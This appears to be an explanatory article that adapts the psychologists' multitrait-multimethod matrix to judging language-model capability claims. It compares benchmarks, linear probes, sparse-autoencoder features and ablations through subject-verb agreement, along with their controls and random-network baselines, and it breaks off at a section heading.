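# Multitrait-multimethod designs for measuring AI capabilities with probes, circuits and behavioral tests

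## What is a multitrait-multimethod matrix?

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations that helps researchers judge whether a test measures the attribute it is meant to measure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced it for psychological tests. The same reasoning applies when someone concludes from a score that a language model has a capability such as arithmetic.

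The table addresses the problem that two tests may agree because they measure the same thing or because they share a design. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike looked at ratings of teachers and found that marks for intelligence correlated 0.63 with marks for voice quality. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect linear relation; 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Thorndike thought 0.63 was unreasonably high and attributed it to what psychologists call the halo effect, in which raters with a good general impression of a teacher give that teacher high marks for everything. But he had only common sense to support this explanation, and anyone who believed that intelligent people have good voices could have cited the same correlation as evidence.

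Instruments can cause the same trouble as human judges. Campbell and Fiske also cite a 1937 study of rats in which hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated 0.87. Two rounds of the hunger measurement on the wheel correlated only 0.83 with each other. The two drives may really be that closely related, or some rats may simply run more than others, whether hungry or thirsty. A second apparatus might distinguish these explanations, but more data from the wheel would not.

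### Constructs, reliability and validity

Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a "construct", which a tester postulates and then infers from test performance. Construct validity concerns how well the evidence supports that inference, a question that arises whenever no single outside standard is good enough to settle what the test measures.

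Their example is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' finances should give different results from a threat to their grades. Suppose the test also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results would favor anxiety over ambition, and the missing correlations would be as important to that conclusion as the ones that were found.

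Campbell and Fiske turned this into two requirements. Measures of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different constructs should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). They called a construct on which people differ, such as assertiveness or honesty, a trait. A method is a way of producing a score, such as a questionnaire, a teacher's rating or an observer's record of behavior. Every test combines a trait with a method, and both affect the scores. The variation in scores that comes from the method is called method variance.

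Reliability is a separate matter. It is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it by the same method. In classical test theory, the traditional statistical treatment of test scores, an observed score X is the sum of a "true" score T and random error E:

X = T + E

reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

The word "true" is misleading because T includes everything that recurs from one occasion to the next. A rater who is fond of a particular teacher will still be fond of them next week, so this halo effect counts towards T and makes the ratings more reliable.

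Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Giving the same test twice is at the reliability end. Comparing two halves of a test is slightly closer to the validity end, because the questions differ, and comparing a questionnaire with a stranger's observations is much closer. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence about the trait when the two methods have less in common.

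### The cells of the matrix

The smallest useful matrix has two traits and two methods. Trochim's online textbook page *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* describes an imaginary study of sixth-grade students, using numbers that Campbell and Fiske made up to illustrate the idea. Part of that example covers self-esteem and self-disclosure (how readily a child shares personal information), each measured by a questionnaire and by a teacher's rating.

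| | Self-esteem, questionnaire | Self-disclosure, questionnaire | Self-esteem, teacher | Self-disclosure, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem, questionnaire | (0.89) | | | |
| Self-disclosure, questionnaire | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Self-esteem, teacher | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Self-disclosure, teacher | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The upper half is empty because it would repeat the lower half. The figures in parentheses on the diagonal are reliabilities, which replace the 1s of an ordinary correlation table. The remaining cells differ in whether the two measures share a trait, a method or neither.

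| Kind of cell | Trait | Method | Campbell and Fiske's term | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | same | same | monotrait-monomethod | 0.89, 0.89, 0.93, 0.94 |
| Convergent correlation | same | different | monotrait-heteromethod | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Same-method correlation | different | same | heterotrait-monomethod | 0.51, 0.68 |
| Cross correlation | different | different | heterotrait-heteromethod | 0.22, 0.22 |

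Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for reading such a table:

1. The convergent correlations are clearly above zero, and large enough to make the measures worth pursuing.
2. Each convergent correlation exceeds the cross correlations in its row and column.
3. Each convergent correlation also exceeds the same-method correlations of the measures involved.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

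Meeting the first is evidence of convergent validity. The other three concern discriminant validity.

In the example, both convergent correlations are 0.57, well above zero and the cross correlations of 0.22. They are also slightly higher than the same-method correlation for the questionnaire (0.51), but lower than the one for the teachers (0.68). A teacher's rating of a child's self-esteem therefore predicts the same teacher's rating of self-disclosure better than it predicts the child's own answers on self-esteem. Campbell and Fiske chose numbers that fail this last comparison because they thought such failures were typical of research on individual differences.

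Two traits make only one pair, so they can't show a pattern of correlations across pairs. The full example has a third trait, locus of control, which is a person's sense of whether they control events. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate more with each other than either does with locus of control. This pattern holds within every method and between every two methods, as the fourth criterion requires.

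A test should correlate more strongly with another test of the same trait than with a different test of a different trait. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed this requirement, sometimes even when their convergent correlations looked respectable by themselves. In a 1956 study of 166 people, peer ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but they also correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of effort.

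The table also shows roughly how much the method contributes. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate 0.51 when both scores come from the questionnaire and 0.22 when they come from different methods. If the measures are about equally reliable, the gap suggests method variance. The remaining 0.22 is harder to interpret, because the two traits might really be related or the questionnaire and the teachers might share a bias. Campbell and Fiske therefore expected evidence of relative validity at best, meaning that measures of one trait share something beyond what the methods share.

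Reading a matrix takes judgment, and Trochim likens it to a physician's reading of an X-ray. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original 1959 criteria had no significance tests and used raw correlations, which random error distorts. Statisticians have since developed formal models to address these problems, but they still make recognizably the same comparisons.

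### One matrix that fails and one that does fairly well

Campbell and Fiske collected matrices from the literature. One of the earliest, from 1934, covers courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in schoolchildren, with each trait measured by both peer ratings and a word-association test.

The convergent correlations were 0.13 for courtesy, 0.12 for honesty, 0.10 for poise and 0.16 for school drive. Among the peer ratings, different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, nearly as high as the ratings' reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. Classmates who rated a child as courteous also tended to rate that child as honest, poised and keen. The cross correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.16, so they were about as high as the convergent ones. Only the convergent correlation for school drive, 0.16, was higher than all the cross correlations in its row and column. These four traits were the most valid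 of the eight in the original study.

The correlation is low partly because the word-association test had reliabilities of only 0.28 to 0.42, and an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with other measures. But low reliability doesn't fully explain the result. Two measures of exactly the same courtesy trait, with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.28, would be expected to correlate about 0.48, and the observed correlation was 0.13.

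Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for this kind of failure: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing and people behave differently in each testing situation. The third would be a discovery about the trait, and a reason to revise the concept before discarding the tests.

Their more successful case comes from an assessment of trainee clinical psychologists, with usable data on 124 first-year students. Each student rated himself on 22 traits. Three teammates who had lived with him for six days and gone through the assessment with him also rated him, and the researchers took the median of their ratings. Three staff members then discussed him and agreed on a joint rating. The three methods are therefore staff ratings, teammate ratings and self-ratings. To keep the example readable, Campbell and Fiske picked five traits, one from each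 cluster found in an earlier statistical analysis. The convergent correlations were as follows.

| Trait | Staff and teammates | Staff and self | Teammates and self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Cheerful | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Serious | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Unshakable Poise | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Broad Interests | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Assertiveness does well by every standard in the paper. Its lowest convergent correlation is 0.46, while its highest correlation with any of the other four traits is 0.37 within a method and 0.41 between methods. The convergent correlations for cheerfulness, seriousness and broad interests are higher than their between-method correlations with other traits, with two exceptions. Poise is the weakest trait. Staff ratings of poise correlated 0.20 with teammates' ratings of poise but 0.38 with their ratings of cheerfulness, so staff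 and teammates can hardly have had the same quality in mind.

The pattern of correlations among the traits was also much the same regardless of who did the rating. The 22 traits form 231 pairs, and each pair has one correlation in the teammates' ratings and another in the self-ratings. These two sets of correlations correlated 0.84 with each other.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The staff had seen the other ratings before giving their own, which probably raised their agreement with the teammates. The comparison between teammate and self ratings is the cleanest, and its correlations are mostly lower. Choosing one trait from each cluster also made the result look better. In the full set of 22 traits, many of which are similar, no trait belonging to a cluster consistently correlated more highly with itself across sources than with other traits rated by the same source.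 Even for assertiveness, self-ratings correlated 0.48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness, slightly higher than the 0.46 with their ratings of assertiveness. On the easier comparison, with correlations between different traits rated by different sources, 13 of the 22 traits passed a rough significance test for all three pairs of sources. Campbell and Fiske considered this typical of the best that personality ratings could offer at the time.

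Choosing one trait per cluster affects any study of this design because discriminant validity is always relative to the other traits in the table. A researcher can easily show that a measure of poise differs from a measure of aesthetic taste, but this doesn't show that it differs from a measure of leadership. No study can rule out every alternative. Campbell and Fiske advised including at least two traits that ought to be independent, and making the methods as independent as the traits allow.

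### One tester's method is another's trait

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Psychologists call this tendency acquiescence, and it is an example of a response set. It is a nuisance to someone measuring anxiety, but another researcher may want to study it. Campbell and Fiske remarked that one tester's unwanted response set may be another tester's trait, so the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to know.

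They demonstrated this with data from 1936 on a test of social intelligence and a test of general mental alertness. Both tests had parts that drew on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. Suppose first that social intelligence and alertness are the traits, and that the three kinds of task are the methods. The convergent correlations for social intelligence are 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. The cross correlations run from 0.29 to 0.40, so the data are not evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability.

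The roles can also be exchanged, so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary are the traits, and social and abstract content are two methods of testing them. The correlations are the same, but the convergent values are now 0.31 for memory, 0.48 for comprehension and 0.47 for vocabulary, and the last two are higher than their cross correlations. The exchange turns every convergent correlation into a same-method correlation and vice versa, but cross correlations remain cross correlations. Campbell and Fiske concluded that comparing convergent with cross correlations is the most generally useful test, because both are always between measures that use different methods.

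Marsh and colleagues go further and treat traits and methods as equally important. They apply the design to an international survey of schoolchildren in which the traits include interest and self-concept, and school subjects such as physics and biology take the place of methods. Physics is not a source of bias in a student's interest, so the differences between subjects are worth studying in their own right. Researchers have to decide case by case whether the second dimension is a source of bias or a subject of study, preferably before they look at the correlations.

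### From traits to capabilities

Applying the design to language models means replacing traits with capabilities. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a capability is a construct in the psychologists' sense, because researchers can only infer it from performance. His example is mathematical reasoning. Scores on MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of mathematics problems, should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on a geography or history quiz. If all the scores correlate equally, they may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

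This test is sound but limited, because every score in it comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, agreement between two benchmarks is still fairly close to reliability. To use methods that differ more, researchers need evidence beyond the model's ordinary answers. They can get it by inspecting and altering a language model's computation, which they can't do with a trainee psychologist.

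A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to a vector, a list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have tried for about a decade to recover properties of a text, such as sentence length, from a layer's activations.

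This makes three more methods possible besides the benchmark. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns many directions in the activations without labels. Each direction is called a feature, and only a few features are active on any input. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace part of the model's computation and see which behavior changes.

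A study might measure two capabilities, arithmetic and geographical knowledge, with two methods, a benchmark and a probe. The convergent correlation for arithmetic is between its benchmark and probe scores. The two same-method correlations are between arithmetic and geography, one using benchmark scores and the other using probe scores. The cross correlations pair the arithmetic benchmark with the geography probe, and the geography benchmark with the arithmetic probe. If the arithmetic probe correlates as strongly with the geography benchmark as with the arithmetic benchmark, its correlation with the arithmetic benchmark is weak evidence that the probe measures arithmetic.

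The number of correlations grows quickly as capabilities and methods are added. With t capabilities and m methods, there are t × m scores. They give t × m(m − 1)/2 convergent correlations, m × t(t − 1)/2 same-method correlations and t(t − 1) × m(m − 1)/2 cross correlations. For example, five capabilities and four methods give 20 scores and 190 correlations, of which 30 are convergent, 40 are same-method and 120 are cross.

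*Measurement theory*, a page from the Mechanistic Validity project, observes that a probe that reaches 85 percent accuracy every time is consistently extracting something. As with tests of people, that reliability doesn't show that the probe measures the property it is labeled with. The same page applies the matrix to circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers believe carry out a task. Circuits take the place of traits, and the procedures for finding them take the place of methods. The circuits that two procedures find for the same task should be more alike than the circuits that one procedure finds for different tasks. If a procedure picks out much the same components whatever the task, the supposed circuit may partly be a product of the procedure.

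## What do benchmarks, probes, features and ablations each measure?

Filling in the matrix requires one score per capability from each method, for every model in the study. Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example because researchers have studied it with all four methods. In English, a present-tense verb must match its subject in number, so "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would wrongly choose "is". Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers agreement an interesting test because language models read text in sequence and have no built-in representation of sentence structure.

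### Benchmarks

An agreement benchmark usually consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the point of grammar under test. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested seven models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. The model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability:

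accuracy = pairs in which P(grammatical) > P(ungrammatical) / all pairs

Guessing would score 50 percent.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They cut each sentence off before the verb and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The sentences came in pairs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and a model earned credit only if it chose correctly for both. Early in training, their models gave the singular verb the higher probability whatever the subject was, which is correct for half of the individual sentences but never for both sentences in a pair.

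They also computed a graded score, the agreement gap:

G = average of log( P(correct verb) / P(wrong verb) )

The two scores can move in opposite directions. In pythia-1b, a small open model, accuracy on agreement fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent between training step 2,000 and the end of training, while the gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48. Because the choice of score can determine whether a model appears to have improved, it is safer to choose the scoring rule before seeing any correlations.

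Researchers can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. Millière reports that Dentella and colleagues did this in 2023 with three variants of GPT-3 and found low accuracy and a tendency to answer yes. Hu and colleagues later compared the probabilities that models assigned to the same sentences, and the models they tested scored at or near the ceiling on most of the phenomena. To answer the question, a model has to know what "grammatical" means as well as the grammar itself. Asking the model and comparing probabilities are arguably different methods, although both are benchmarks.

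A benchmark score supports the claim that a model prefers the correct verb in sentences like the ones tested, but it provides little evidence about how the model does so. Extra test items serve as controls that would expose a shortcut. Some contain attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". Millière describes an early recurrent language model that had an error rate of only 6.78 percent on simple sentences but did much worse than chance with four attractors. Other researchers replaced the content words with random ones to make grammatical nonsense, which removes clues from meaning and word frequency. Recurrent models were only slightly less accurate on these sentences.

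### Linear probes

With a probe, the researcher ignores the model's choice of verb and tries to read the subject's number from its activations:

1. Collect sentences and label each one by whether its subject is singular or plural.
2. Run the model on them and record the activation at a chosen layer and token.
3. Train a linear classifier on some of the sentences to predict the label from the activation.
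4. Score the classifier on the remaining sentences.

A common choice of classifier is logistic regression:

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Here a is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. The score is either accuracy on the held-out sentences or the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen plural sentence gets a higher value than a randomly chosen singular one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

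The choice of token makes a large difference. A probe at "keys" can find the subject's number by recognizing the word, but a probe at "cabinet" can find it only if the model has carried it forward from the earlier word. Researchers can also combine the tokens of a text, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares four ways of doing so, including taking the mean and using only the last token. A matrix needs a single score, so researchers also have to pick one layer. Picking the layer by its test score would inflate the result, so they can use a separate validation set to pick it instead.

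A probe can also score well by memorizing which nouns are plural in its training data, without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a check called a control task. The researcher assigns a random label to every word in the vocabulary, relabels the data and trains the same kind of probe again. For agreement, "keys" might be labeled "singular" wherever it occurs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gave each word a random part of speech. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words.

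selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose one probe scores 95 percent on the real labels and 60 percent on the random ones, while another scores 97 and 90. The second is more accurate, but its selectivity is 7 points, compared with 35 for the first. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

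The random labels have to control for the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An agreement study could similarly shuffle labels among sentences with the same noun just before the verb.

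### Sparse-autoencoder features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from that list. The usual equations, as in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), are:

f = σ(W h + c)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

W, c and b are learned numbers, and σ is a function that keeps the strengths from being negative. Each d is the direction of one feature, and the matching f is how strongly that feature is active. In the original form, training minimizes the following loss:

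loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, so most features are zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. Newer versions enforce sparsity more directly. JumpReLU autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and TopK autoencoders keep only the k strongest features.

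In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M activations, using 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The autoencoders still failed to reconstruct between 1 and 15 percent of the variance, and that missing part may contain information about agreement.

This training doesn't use agreement labels, so the researcher has to find the relevant features afterwards. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) does this by comparing how strongly each feature responds to the two classes. For agreement, this would mean averaging each feature's strength on singular and on plural training sentences, then keeping the k features whose averages differ most. A linear classifier would then learn to predict the label from those k features alone, and its AUC on held-out sentences would be the score. This classifier is a kind of probe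 and uses the same labels as the linear probe, so the two methods are less independent than they sound.

Features can also be chosen by their effect on the output. Marks and colleagues took pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and estimated what would happen if one feature took the value it has on the other sentence:

indirect effect = m(x, with the feature set to its value on x′) − m(x)

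Here x and x′ are the two sentences and m is log P("are") − log P("is"). Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the effects were approximated from gradients, which estimate how m responds to small changes in each feature. The result comes closer to measuring what the model uses, but it already involves an intervention, so a matrix that also has ablation as a method would contain two similar interventions under different names.

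Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, combined features with benchmark results. They summed a feature's strength over the tokens of each test item and divided by the item's length. They then used these values as weights:

performance on a feature = sum of (item score × feature strength) / sum of feature strengths

If a feature has strength 3 on an item that the model gets right and 1 on an item that it gets wrong, the result is 0.75. This measure helps find weak spots that an overall average hides. However, it is a poor choice for the matrix because its formula includes the benchmark score, which would automatically produce some agreement between the two methods.

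The contrast score supports the modest claim that a few of the learned directions are enough to tell singular from plural. Its control is a set of untrained directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built autoencoders in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns were random. These did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In an artificial setup with known true features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, despite explaining about 71 percent of the variance. An AUC of 0.72 therefore means little without the score for random directions on the same task.

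Researchers can make a similar comparison when they edit features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 32,000 agreement prompts and compares selected features with random sets of active ones. It also includes prompts in which only the distracting noun changes. The correct verb stays the same, so an edit that tracks the subject should leave it unchanged. Retraining creates a further difficulty because autoencoders that start from different random seeds learn partly different features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports.

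### Ablations

A researcher can ablate a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), a feature or a whole layer. The researcher can overwrite its activations with any of several kinds of values.

| Ablation | Replacement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Simple, but 0 may be a value that the part rarely has |
| Mean | The part's average over a dataset | Keeps the usual level and removes differences between inputs |
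| Resample | The part's value on another input | Realistic, but the result depends on the other input |

Some parts are necessary for everything. Yao and colleagues found that ablating the earliest feedforward layer at the subject was destructive in general, and they left it out of their analysis. A large drop in agreement after such an ablation would not be evidence that the layer is specific to agreement. For the matrix, it makes sense to subtract the damage done elsewhere:

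drop on a task = accuracy before ablation − accuracy after ablation

ablation score for agreement = drop on agreement − average drop on the other tasks

If ablating the chosen part lowers accuracy by 25 points on agreement and by an average of 5 points on arithmetic, geography and other tasks, the score is 20. The score also depends on the model's accuracy before ablation. A model that scores 60 percent on minimal pairs can lose only 10 points before it reaches chance, while a model at 95 percent can lose 45. This alone would produce some correlation between benchmark and ablation scores, so the researcher should also report the starting accuracy.

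Kryvosheieva and colleagues show how to choose which part of a model to ablate without using the test items. They took half of the sentence pairs for a phenomenon and found the 1 percent of units whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points across phenomena and models, compared with 1.68 points when they ablated a random 1 percent. The random ablation is an essential control because deleting any 1 percent of a network does some harm. The average drop from ablating the selected units varied widely between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. Ablating the selected units also did more damage than ablating random ones under mean ablation.

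Overwriting a part with its value on a carefully chosen sentence answers a narrower question. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ only in the number of the subject. If moving a part's activation from one sentence to the other changes the verb, the part carries something that depends on that number. Yao and colleagues used this swap together with mean ablation and expressed both results as fractions:

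necessity = (G − G after mean ablation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after the swap) / (G − G on the other sentence)

Each gap is the log probability of the original sentence's verb minus that of the other sentence's verb, so it is negative on the other sentence. In pythia-1b, mean ablation of a group of 18 neurons and one attention head reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 percent. The swap changed the gap from 3.48 to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have changed it to −3.48, so the swap produced 83 percent of the full change, which is its sufficiency.

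### Circuits and their faithfulness

That group of neurons is a circuit, and finding one takes a search followed by a test. Yao and colleagues first scored each neuron with a gradient method that estimates how much it pushes the model towards the correct verb. They also tested attention heads one at a time by ablation and swapping, and found that a single head carried most of the number information to the position of the verb. They added a few neurons found by other means, which gave 21 candidates, and then removed any that made almost no difference, which left 18. They acknowledge that the process involved judgment and that a better or smaller circuit may exist.

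Marks and colleagues automated more of the search. They treated every sparse-autoencoder feature as a node in a graph, along with the part of each activation that the features did not reconstruct. They estimated each node's indirect effect and kept the nodes above a threshold, then did the same for the connections, so a lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

The usual test of a circuit is the reverse of an ordinary ablation. The researcher leaves the circuit alone, ablates everything outside it and checks how much of the behavior survives:

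faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a measure of the behavior, such as the agreement gap. "Circuit" means only the circuit is intact, and "nothing" means every part is ablated. If the gap is 3.5 for the whole model, 0 for the fully ablated model and 2.8 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.8. If the circuit is complete, ablating it and keeping the rest should give a value near 0 in the same formula. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's agreement behavior, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500.

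The ratio can exceed its ideal value of 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), circuits for two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence had faithfulness values of 0.20 and 3.48. The second circuit's difference between the two continuations was more than three times the full model's, perhaps because the ablation had removed parts that worked against it. A negative value means the circuit favors the wrong answer. Faithfulness also depends on the kind of ablation, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows for a well-known circuit that identifies names.

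*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, splits faithfulness into two scores for this reason. One measures how much a circuit helps performance, and higher is better. The other measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, and 0 is best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100 of its random sets.

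Faithfulness divides a circuit's performance by the full model's performance, so it does not measure capability. A model that is bad at agreement can have a circuit that reproduces its weak behavior perfectly, and the resulting faithfulness of 1 would be misleading in a matrix meant to show how capable each model is. Faithfulness is better suited to checking a circuit before the researcher ablates it and records the drop in performance.

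### What each score estimates

Answering a question about a capability often requires stronger evidence than a method can produce. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use two terms from statistics to separate the question from the evidence. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates a quantity from data. Mistakes arise when the estimator approximates something other than the estimand.

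Questions about a model fall on three levels. Associational questions ask whether two things occur together, and interventional questions ask how changing one affects the other on average. Counterfactual questions concern a single case, such as whether the model would have chosen a different verb in a particular sentence if a particular neuron had been off. Evidence from one level doesn't settle a question on the next. The table applies these levels to subject-verb agreement.

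| Method | What the researcher wants to know | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Has the model learned the agreement rule? | How often it prefers the correct verb on sentences of the tested kind |
| Linear probe | Does the model use the subject's number? | How well a linear classifier can recover the number from activations |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Does the model have its own feature for number? | How well a few learned directions separate singular from plural |
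| Ablation | Is this the part that handles agreement? | How much agreement changes, on average, under this replacement of this part |

A probe gives associational evidence. If it recovers the subject's number from layer 10, that layer contains the information in a form a linear classifier can use. The model may still choose the verb form using something else, such as another property from an earlier layer that correlates with number. Sparse autoencoders have the additional problem that different sets of features can achieve a similarly low loss, so Joshi and colleagues treat the features as one possible description of the activations.

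Ablation goes further because the researcher changes part of the model, but the conclusion still applies only to the tested sentences and the chosen replacement. Joshi and colleagues reserve the word "necessary" for the claim that a particular output would have been different without that part. Yao and colleagues' necessity score is an average over many sentences, so it counts as interventional evidence in this scheme despite its name. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method allowed.

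*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of why ablation can't identify the one responsible part. Suppose that two nodes, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and that the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting just one node to 0 never changes the output, because the other still copies the input. Ablation would therefore give each node a score of zero, although the model uses both. Each node alone is also a perfectly faithful circuit, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help because the two are the same size. Setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that both are connected to it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible circuits.

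### Apparent structure in random networks

The title of that paper refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The equivalent for a language model is to randomize its weights and repeat the analysis. The randomized network has learned nothing, so a method that still finds a capability in it must be detecting something else.

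In one test, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. They repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. At every layer, the probes on the trained model did much better than guessing, but the difference between them and the probes on the random networks was not statistically significant. Probes can work on a random network because it still gives different words different activations, and the words in a review are good evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film.

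The comparison gives a p-value, which is small when few random networks match the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (number of random networks + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05, which keeps the test affordable.

Results were better for other properties. When the probes identified parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. The third test probed pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the end, while the trained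 layers increased it slightly. The final trained layers were clearly better than the random ones, so the model adds some information, but most of what the probe found was there before the first layer.

A control task and an untrained network rule out different explanations for a probe's accuracy. A control task trains the probe on the same model with different labels, which shows how much the probe can memorize. Training the probe with the original labels on an untrained network shows how much of its accuracy comes from the input and the architecture. A study of subject-verb agreement needs both controls, because a probe can learn that "keys" is plural from any network that can tell words apart. A reasonable score for the matrix is the probe's accuracy minus its average accuracy on untrained copies of the same model.

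Sparse autoencoders also need to be compared against a random-model baseline. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes on ordinary activations reached 94 percent accuracy in a trained model and 84 percent in a random one. Autoencoders trained on the real model did significantly better than those trained on the random one on most of the supervised tests. But Heap and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that high automatic ratings of a feature's interpretability don't alone establish that the feature comes from learned computation.

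Untrained networks are less useful as a control for the other two methods. A random model scores at chance on minimal pairs, so it has no above-chance agreement accuracy for an ablation to reduce. Ablating random parts of the trained model is a more informative control. Circuit searches can still produce misleading explanations, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches in toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behavior, even when the weights were random.

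## What should the scores be correlated across?

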